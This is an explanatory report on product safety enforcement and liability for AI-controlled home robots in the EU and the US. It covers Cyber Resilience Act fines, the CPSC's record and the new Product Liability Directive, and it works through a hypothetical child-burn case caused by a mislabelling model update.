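The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, but the power to fine companies that ignore it appears to start 15 months later. Under Article 71, only Article 14, on reporting, and Articles 35 to 51, on notified bodies, apply earlier than the rest of the Act. Fines are in Article 64, so they would start with the rest of the Act on 11 December 2027. ComplexDiscovery found no official guidance on enforcement before that date, and no authority has confirmed this reading.

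The gap probably covers more than fines. According to Freshfields, the authorities' powers under the Act to demand documents and order corrections are in Articles 52 onwards, which aren't among the articles that apply early either. Fining a maker in 2028 for a report it failed to send in November 2026 would also be difficult, because EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The maker could still face action under other laws. For example, data protection authorities can already fine a company that fails to notify them that strangers have watched a family through the home helper's camera.

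A correction in July 2025 fixed the drafting error described earlier. The Act's exemption for small firms that miss the 24-hour deadline now extends to paragraph 2 of the article, which sets the fines for failing to report.

| EU law | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, security requirements and the maker's main duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 11 December 2027, on the plain text |
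| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties, including those of importers and distributors | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act, misleading information given to authorities | €5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | The same |
| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7%; the higher for large firms, the lower for small and medium-sized ones | 2 August 2025 |
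| AI Act, most other breaches | €15 million or 3%, with the same rule | When each duty starts, such as 2 August 2026 for transparency |
| AI Act, suppliers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| Machinery, toy, radio and general product safety law | Each member state decides | In force; 20 January 2027 for the Machinery Regulation |

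The last row matters most for physical injuries, and the fines can be small. Germany's Product Safety Act of 2021 capped them at 100,000 euros for the more serious breaches and 10,000 euros for the rest. A large vacuum brand would lose far more money if it had to stop selling a model.

### The American route

The CPSC depends even more on companies reporting defects, because nobody has to show it a technical file. After a report, CPSC staff ask the company for complaints, drawings and sales figures, judge how serious the hazard is, and agree on a recall. The agency's weekly notices, such as that of 19 November (CPSC, 2026), list these recalls separately from warnings.

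The CPSC issues a *unilateral warning* when a company refuses a recall or can't be reached. In the warning, the agency tells owners to stop using the product, but they get no repair or refund. Federal law bans the sale of recalled products, but the ban doesn't explicitly include products that are only under a warning. So a shop could probably keep selling a home robot after a warning, since no mandatory standard covers its arm.

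Companies that resist a warning may still agree to a recall under pressure. Peloton had received more than 100 reports of people and pets dragged under its treadmills, according to The American Prospect (2025). It resisted a CPSC warning in April 2021 but agreed to a recall within three weeks. A company with no American office and no well-known brand has much less to lose by refusing. If a company still refuses, the CPSC can start proceedings to order a recall, but these are slow. Its case against Amazon began in July 2021, and the court ruling came in November 2026.

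The agency also looks for patterns in injuries through its surveillance system, NEISS, which collects reports of injuries involving consumer products from a sample of about 100 of the country's roughly 5,000 emergency departments. If one of the Ohio importer's 500 home helpers injures someone, the case has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the sample. The system works well for common products such as ladders but is poorly suited to a new robot with a few hundred owners.

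The CPSC is now replacing the system and wants far more data from hospitals. A letter to the agency published by Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that the new version would collect the names, birthdates and addresses of emergency patients, including many not injured by a product. More complete records could reveal hazards in rare products sooner, but the agency could get much of that benefit without collecting names.

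### The CPSC's record and its critics

The CPSC (2026) called Feldman's first year as acting chairman the most active in its history. It counted 542 recalls and warnings, 32 percent more than the year before, and about 26 million recalled items. It screened roughly 70,000 products at ports, sent online platforms more than 88,250 takedown notices, and imposed $38.4 million in civil penalties and restitution.

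These increases are real, but the total of 542 combines recalls with a record number of warnings, so it doesn't show how many owners got a remedy. More than five million of the recalled items were above-ground swimming pools. The takedown notices covered both recalled products and others that broke the rules, so many of them concerned hazards the agency already knew about.

Penalties in 2026 were heavy, but the number of notices may have fallen. *CPSC Escalates Enforcement in 2026*, by the lawyer Ellis (2026), lists an $11.5 million civil penalty for late reporting, an $8 million criminal fine and a campaign against fake safety labels. The near-maximum penalty against the treadmill seller followed in August. *Consumer Product Recalls 2026* (Moraru, 2026) counts only 371 notices up to 25 November, a pace of about 410 a year. If that unofficial count covers the same notices as the CPSC's, which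 is uncertain, the total is down by about a quarter.

The critics mostly worry about capacity. The CPSC had about 545 employees in fiscal 2024 and asked for 459 in its 2026 budget, according to Mondaq. Its 2027 request is again for 459 posts and $135 million, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calculates that this would cut staff by 14 percent and funding by 10 percent from 2025. Former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026).

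Both sides cite the agency's inspector general. In October the CPSC publicised his praise for its new leadership, better performance measures and a new data centre for finding unsafe products and illegal shipments, but the same report lists resources, risk management and computer security as challenges. In an earlier review, *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the CPSC Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how the agency calculates staff costs and checks its performance figures, which make it hard to set the right number of staff. Both the CPSC and its critics would therefore struggle to prove whether 459 people are enough.

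Leadership has been unstable too. The president removed three commissioners in May 2025, and one of the remaining two resigned in August. Feldman then ran the agency alone, using powers that the two had voted to give the chairman. When Mondaq described this arrangement, no court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The agency regained a quorum, the minimum number of members for formal decisions, on 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Feldman's term ended in October, but he may stay for up to a year.

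The administration also wants to move the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services under an assistant secretary, as Mondaq reported, but the agency remains separate unless Congress approves the move. Consumer groups argue that independence protects safety decisions from politics. The National Consumers League (2026) warned of a "regulatory black hole" that would let dangerous goods through.

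Small companies may notice that they are getting less help from the CPSC before they notice weaker enforcement. The agency has closed its office for training foreign businesses, which could have advised a manufacturer in Shenzhen. In June 2025, staff told The American Prospect that its office for guiding small firms was no longer fully functioning.

### Proposed remedies

The Commission plans to revise the EU's market surveillance rules in a *European Product Act*, which it promised for 2026. Euronews reported in *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) that a draft included liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and central enforcement. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), also wants stricter rules on putting products on the market, arguing that unsafe imports hurt consumers and law-abiding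 European firms.

Marketplace liability looks like the most useful of these ideas. A platform has money in the EU, and it can identify its sellers and withhold their payments, which an inspector in Lyon cannot do with a company in Shenzhen. However, a cautious platform may demand more documents from small makers, or drop them. Liability would also not cover robots that sellers ship from their own websites.

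A fee on low-value items could pay for testing. One cent on each of the 5.9 billion that arrived in 2025 would have raised 59 million euros, enough for about 29,500 tests if each cost 2,000 euros. The money would help with robots only if authorities spent some of it on security and AI specialists.

One specialist laboratory could serve all 27 EU states, since it makes little sense for each to build its own for attacking a robot's servers and testing its language model. National authorities already test some products together in joint projects run by the Commission. ENISA can also use the reports it receives from manufacturers to propose products for sweeps under the Cyber Resilience Act. Pooled testing needs no liability law and could start soon, but it will help little unless authorities act on the results.

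Central enforcement could reduce the differences between countries, but it can be slow. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and fined the company 19 months later.

Digital product passports will help customs officers see at once that a toy has no paperwork, and computers could compare millions of entries with past alerts. But the passport becomes compulsory for toys only in August 2030, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require one for the home helper. Dishonest sellers can also enter false information in a passport, just as they can print a false CE marking. To help officers stop the 790-euro robot, a passport would have to link to a test report that the laboratory itself confirms.

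## Who pays when a robot causes harm

When no authority stops a dangerous robot, the people it injures have to claim compensation themselves. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers units placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes companies liable for damage from defective products even if they were careful. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI.

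### What the directive covers

The European Union's product liability directive now counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive also covers *related services*, which are digital services that a product needs for at least one of its functions. The preamble gives the example of a voice assistant that controls a device. The directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a robot maker that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects.

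Victims can claim for injury, for damage to property other than the defective product, and for the loss of private data. The new directive removes the previous one's exclusion of the first 500 euros of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Parents could therefore claim if a talking toy caused a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The CPSC's acting chairman says his agency cannot act on this kind of harm. An intruder who only watches a family through the home helper's camera causes no damage that the directive covers, so the family would have to rely on data protection law.

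A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, including careless use and the behaviour of children. A warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe robot safe, and releasing a better model doesn't prove the old one was defective.

CMS asks what counts as a defect in a robot that keeps learning, and when the defect arises. The directive's preamble partly answers this by stating that manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

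### Changes after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence no longer works if the cause is software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplied the change, agreed to it, or can still send updates to the robot.

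The directive makes a company pay for harm caused by a missing update, though it doesn't require anyone to provide updates. This could matter after the Cyber Resilience Act's support period ends. Suppose the home helper's maker supports a robot for five years, and in the seventh year an attacker uses an unfixed flaw to drive it into someone. The robot is still within the maker's control because the maker can send it updates. The maker could argue that nobody was entitled to expect fixes after the end date shown at the time of sale, but no court has ruled on that. If the owner ignored an available update, a court may reduce the compensation.

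### Evidence and presumptions

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that an outsider can understand if necessary. A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company doesn't disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
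- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

In a technically complex case, the court can also presume the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

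A breach of a safety rule is therefore strong evidence but not final proof, and the rule has to match the harm.

| Breach | Harm | Does the court presume a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller lets the arm move dangerously fast | The arm cuts a child's lip | Yes |
| The login lacks protection that the Cyber Resilience Act requires | An intruder drives the robot into someone | Yes, if the Act's requirements applied to that unit |
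| The importer's address is missing | The arm cuts a child's lip | No, because an address doesn't prevent cuts |
| The robot doesn't keep a safety log that the law requires | The arm cuts a child's lip | Probably, because the preamble lists missing logs among such breaches |

Even when no presumption applies, the court takes safety rules into account. Schroeder and colleagues expect courts to consider breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules when deciding whether a product was defective. A robot that meets every rule can still be defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

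### Whom the victim can claim against

Several companies can be liable for the same injury. Each then owes the victim the full amount, though the victim can collect it only once.

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a firm that puts its brand on another factory's robot | Always, if the robot is defective |
| Maker of a defective component, including software | If the component made the robot defective and the robot maker built it in or agreed to its use |
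| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Warehouse company (fulfilment provider) | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no EU importer or authorised representative |
| Shop or other distributor | If the victim can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online marketplace | On the same terms as a shop, but only if an average buyer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller |

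Under these rules, an authorised representative that lends its name and address to a robot maker for a few hundred euros a year can be liable for a victim's entire compensation. Careful representatives will probably raise their prices or ask robot makers for proof of insurance.

The victim has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the company placed that unit on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update doesn't.

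### Which states have transposed the directive

EU states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

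Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. The Dutch bill was still in the lower house on 3 September, when the government answered a committee's questions about it (*Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026). In late summer, France had a working group but no published draft.

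A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a state transposes it into national law. Until then, a French court would apply France's existing product liability law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A victim who loses compensation because of the delay may be able to sue the state.

Some differences between countries will remain. Finland, for example, doesn't let companies argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. Denmark wants to keep its own rules on distributors, and compensation for pain and suffering will still depend on national law.

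### A burned child in Lyon

Suppose a French distributor imports a home-helper robot in March 2027 and sells it to a family in Lyon. The robot's maker always uses the latest version of an AI model hosted by a supplier. In October 2028, the supplier replaces the model, and all of the maker's home helpers switch to the new version overnight.

A week later, a parent asks the robot to clear a low table where a pan of water is boiling on a portable hob. The robot is programmed not to handle hot objects, but it relies on the model to recognise them. The old version would have labelled the pan as hot cookware, but the new one labels it as a bowl. The arm pulls at the handle, and the pan tips, spilling boiling water on a four-year-old boy. The arm never exceeds its force or speed limits, so the safety controller does not stop it.

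| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hospital treatment and later skin grafts | €48,000 |
| The boy's pain and scarring | €90,000 |
| A parent's lost earnings | €12,000 |
| A ruined rug | €600 |
| Total | €150,600 |

France's public health insurer would pay for most of the treatment and reclaim the money from the companies. The claim doesn't cover the 900-euro robot, because the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself.

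The family can argue that the robot was defective because nobody expects a household robot to pull over a boiling pan next to a child. They can also argue that the maker broke the Machinery Regulation, under which errors in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker's technical file describes the AI as only choosing tasks, but the robot also relied on the AI to prevent burns, so the AI had a safety function that the maker never assessed. A court that agreed that the maker broke the regulation would presume that the robot was defective.

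The family would ask the maker for the robot's logs, model version records and tests. They may also have a reason to sue the model supplier, because the directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case. If the supplier isn't a defendant, access to its internal tests depends on French procedural law.

The maker can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it chose to connect the robot to the hosted model. The supplier's failure to announce the change doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but image models are known to mislabel objects, and a few test pictures of pans might have revealed the problem.

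Last, the maker argues that the parents left a boiling pan within reach of a small child. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A four-year-old isn't responsible for his parents, so on the directive's wording their carelessness doesn't reduce his claim. It could reduce their own claim for lost earnings, and French law may let the companies recover part of the boy's compensation from the parents.

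**The importer's defences.** The distributor may never have heard of the model supplier, but this is not a defence. It is liable for later software changes within the maker's control, even though it handled the robot 19 months before the accident.

The AI model's supplier can't use its contract with the robot maker to limit what it owes the family. Its better argument is that the robot's design caused the defect, which is a complete defence for a component maker. The supplier built the model for general use, and the robot maker decided to rely on it to recognise hot objects. The family could reply that a new version of the model is itself defective if it is much worse at recognising them than the old one. The supplier's argument seems stronger, unless it advertised the model for household robots or hid a known fault.

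### Who bears the loss in the end

Suppose the family collects the full 150,600 euros from the distributor, which is easy to reach. The distributor then claims the money back from the maker. The maker can claim from the supplier only if the supplier is liable too, and the supplier's terms limit that claim to the past year's fees, which were 12,000 euros in the earlier example. The maker would bear at least 138,600 euros, almost 8 percent of its annual sales.

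If the maker is insolvent, the distributor has to pay the compensation, which equals its 225-euro margin on about 670 robots. It could ask the supplier to contribute under French law. The distributor never agreed to the supplier's terms, so their 12,000-euro cap shouldn't bind it, but the supplier could still blame the robot's design. The distributor could also claim from the maker's Dutch representative, which is liable for the same damage.

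The family would be worse off if the maker shipped the robot from its Polish warehouse. There would be no importer, and the family would have to claim from the Dutch representative. If the representative had no money either, the warehouse company still wouldn't be liable, because the directive requires only that a representative exists, even if it can't pay. The supplier would be the last company to sue. France may set up a compensation scheme for such victims but doesn't have to.

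### The same accident in Ohio

Suppose the same accident happens in Ohio with one of the 500 home helpers the Ohio company imported. Treatment costs $180,000, and a jury adds $320,000 for pain and scarring. Ohio limits compensation for pain and suffering in many cases, but not for permanent and substantial physical deformity, which can include severe burn scars.

The family's best claim is probably for a *design defect*. Under Ohio law, it must show that the design's foreseeable risks outweighed its benefits and that a safer design was feasible. One safer design would add a $10 infrared sensor that stops the arm near anything hot. If one robot in 10,000 causes such a burn each year, each burn does $500,000 of harm, and a robot lasts eight years, the expected harm per robot is 8 × $500,000 / 10,000 = $400. Even if burns were ten times rarer, the expected harm would be $40, four times the cost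 of the sensor.

A *manufacturing defect* claim would fail because this robot matches all the others. The family could also claim *failure to warn* if the maker knew that the new model recognised pans less well and didn't tell owners. In Ohio, the duty to warn can continue after the sale.

In the Mondaq article cited earlier, the litigator Ian Stewart writes that such a case needs the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model in use. He expects the first serious home-robot lawsuit to resemble the early cases about Tesla's Autopilot, with long fights over company data. American plaintiffs have no general equivalent of the EU's presumption for complex products, but they can demand far more documents before trial than most European claimants can.

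### Whether the AI model is a product

The robot, including the software inside it, is clearly a product. It is less clear whether a hosted AI model is one, because its supplier delivers nothing physical. Ohio's statute defines a product as tangible personal property. If a hosted model falls outside that definition, an injured person would have to prove that the supplier was careless.

Courts have started to consider, in cases about chatbots, who is liable when AI causes harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier. The companies agreed in January 2026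 to settle this case and several similar ones before a jury or appeals court decided them. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on similar grounds in August 2025, and the company denied responsibility.

A robot case avoids part of this problem, because an instruction to move an arm is hard to defend as speech. However, American law also protects component suppliers, who are generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A company that sells the same model to thousands of customers can argue that neither condition applies. This defence would be much weaker if its engineers had fine-tuned the model for the home helper.

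### Importers, marketplaces and foreign makers

Ohio generally holds a seller liable only for its own carelessness or false claims. But the seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the reach of Ohio's courts. If the manufacturer is in Shenzhen, the three-person import company could easily be left responsible for the $500,000.

State courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for harm from products that other sellers list. In 2020, Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not liable for caffeine powder that another seller had listed on its site and shipped. California appeals courts held Amazon liable in 2020 for a laptop battery that it had stored and shipped, and in 2021 for a hoverboard that the seller had shipped. The recent federal ruling on Amazon concerns recalls and doesn't give injured buyers a claim.

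The family can also sue the maker, but an Ohio court can hear the case only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. Selling 500 robots to an Ohio importer should be enough. The family must then send the court papers through China's Ministry of Justice, with a translation, because China doesn't accept service by post. This often takes more than a year. Even if the family wins, it may not get the money, since the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments and Chinese courts have enforced few American ones.

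### Federal bills

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective design and inadequate warnings, and they couldn't use contracts with business customers to limit that liability unreasonably. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to accept court papers, so the Ohio family could sue the model supplier without sending the papers through Beijing.

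Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how their models work and where they fail. The protection covers AI that professionals, such as doctors, use to serve clients, so it wouldn't help the home helper's supplier.

Congress has passed neither bill. Both will lapse unless it does so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

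### Contract caps and insurance

The one contractual protection the directive allows is for small software firms, which can agree with a manufacturer that it won't reclaim compensation from them. The EU wanted to protect small developers that supply large companies. A small robot maker that buys from a large model supplier, as in the home helper's case, gets no similar protection against the supplier's liability cap.

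The maker therefore needs insurance, although the directive doesn't require it. The premium depends on how often accidents happen, and there is no good data on this for home robots. If one robot in 10,000 caused a 150,600-euro injury each year, the expected cost would be about 15 euros per robot per year, or 120 euros over eight years. That is more than the 110 euros per robot that the home helper's testing and security updates cost. At one in 100,000, the eight-year cost would be 12 euros. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right will probably charge for the higher one or refuse cover.

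Ordinary insurance policies may not cover every injury a robot causes. According to CLM's article, a manufacturer's product liability policy usually covers injuries, but the insurer may not have planned for a robot whose behaviour changes after sale. Cyber policies mostly exclude injuries. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. If the maker's policy includes a broad version of such an exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for the burn.

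Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI models that perform worse than promised, but such a policy doesn't necessarily pay for a child's burns. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for insurance brokers, warns of gaps in business policies under the new law. Brokers profit from such warnings, but Reed Smith also advises companies to check their cover for software faults, data loss and psychological injury.

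The home helper's maker should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers injuries caused by a third party's AI model. The importer should ask to be named on the policy and find out what happens if the maker closes, because many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A victim in the EU may claim up to ten years after the sale, so the maker would have to buy extra cover for those years before it shuts down.

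### Should model suppliers share liability?

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims based on a company's fault easier to prove, including claims for harm that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination. Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that nobody praises an exploding phone charger as innovative, that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage, and that AI companies should be treated the same way. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

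Neither argument settles the case of the burned child. The new directive already treats software as a product, like the phone charger, so a model supplier can be liable if its model is defective. The AI Act gives the child no right to compensation.

The best argument for holding suppliers liable is that they control the part that changed. Only the supplier can retrain the model, and it may be the only company that knows the new version is worse at recognising hot pans. It can also spread the cost over thousands of customers. A 15-person robot maker can't, yet the supplier's contract makes the robot maker bear nearly the whole loss. If the robot maker fails, the cost falls on the importer, which knows even less about the model, or on the family.

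The best argument against making model suppliers pay is that they can't inspect every product that uses their models. An error that causes an injury in a robot would be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photos. The robot maker chose to use the model to control an arm near children, and it could have added a $10 heat sensor. If suppliers had to pay for such decisions, they would probably raise prices or refuse to serve small robot makers, as some already refuse to serve toy makers. Both companies might also insure against the same accident, and buyers would then pay for that insurance twice.

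The case against making the model supplier pay is stronger for errors that any integrator should expect, since every image model sometimes mislabels a pan. It is weaker when the supplier replaces a model without notice or does not disclose a fault it has found, because the robot maker then has no chance to test or adapt. A reasonable rule would make the supplier share the cost in those situations and leave the rest with the robot maker. Courts could get close to this under the directive by treating an unannounced, clearly worse version as a defective component. Large suppliers could avoid most of that liability by giving notice and publishing their test results, which would also help small makers prevent accidents.
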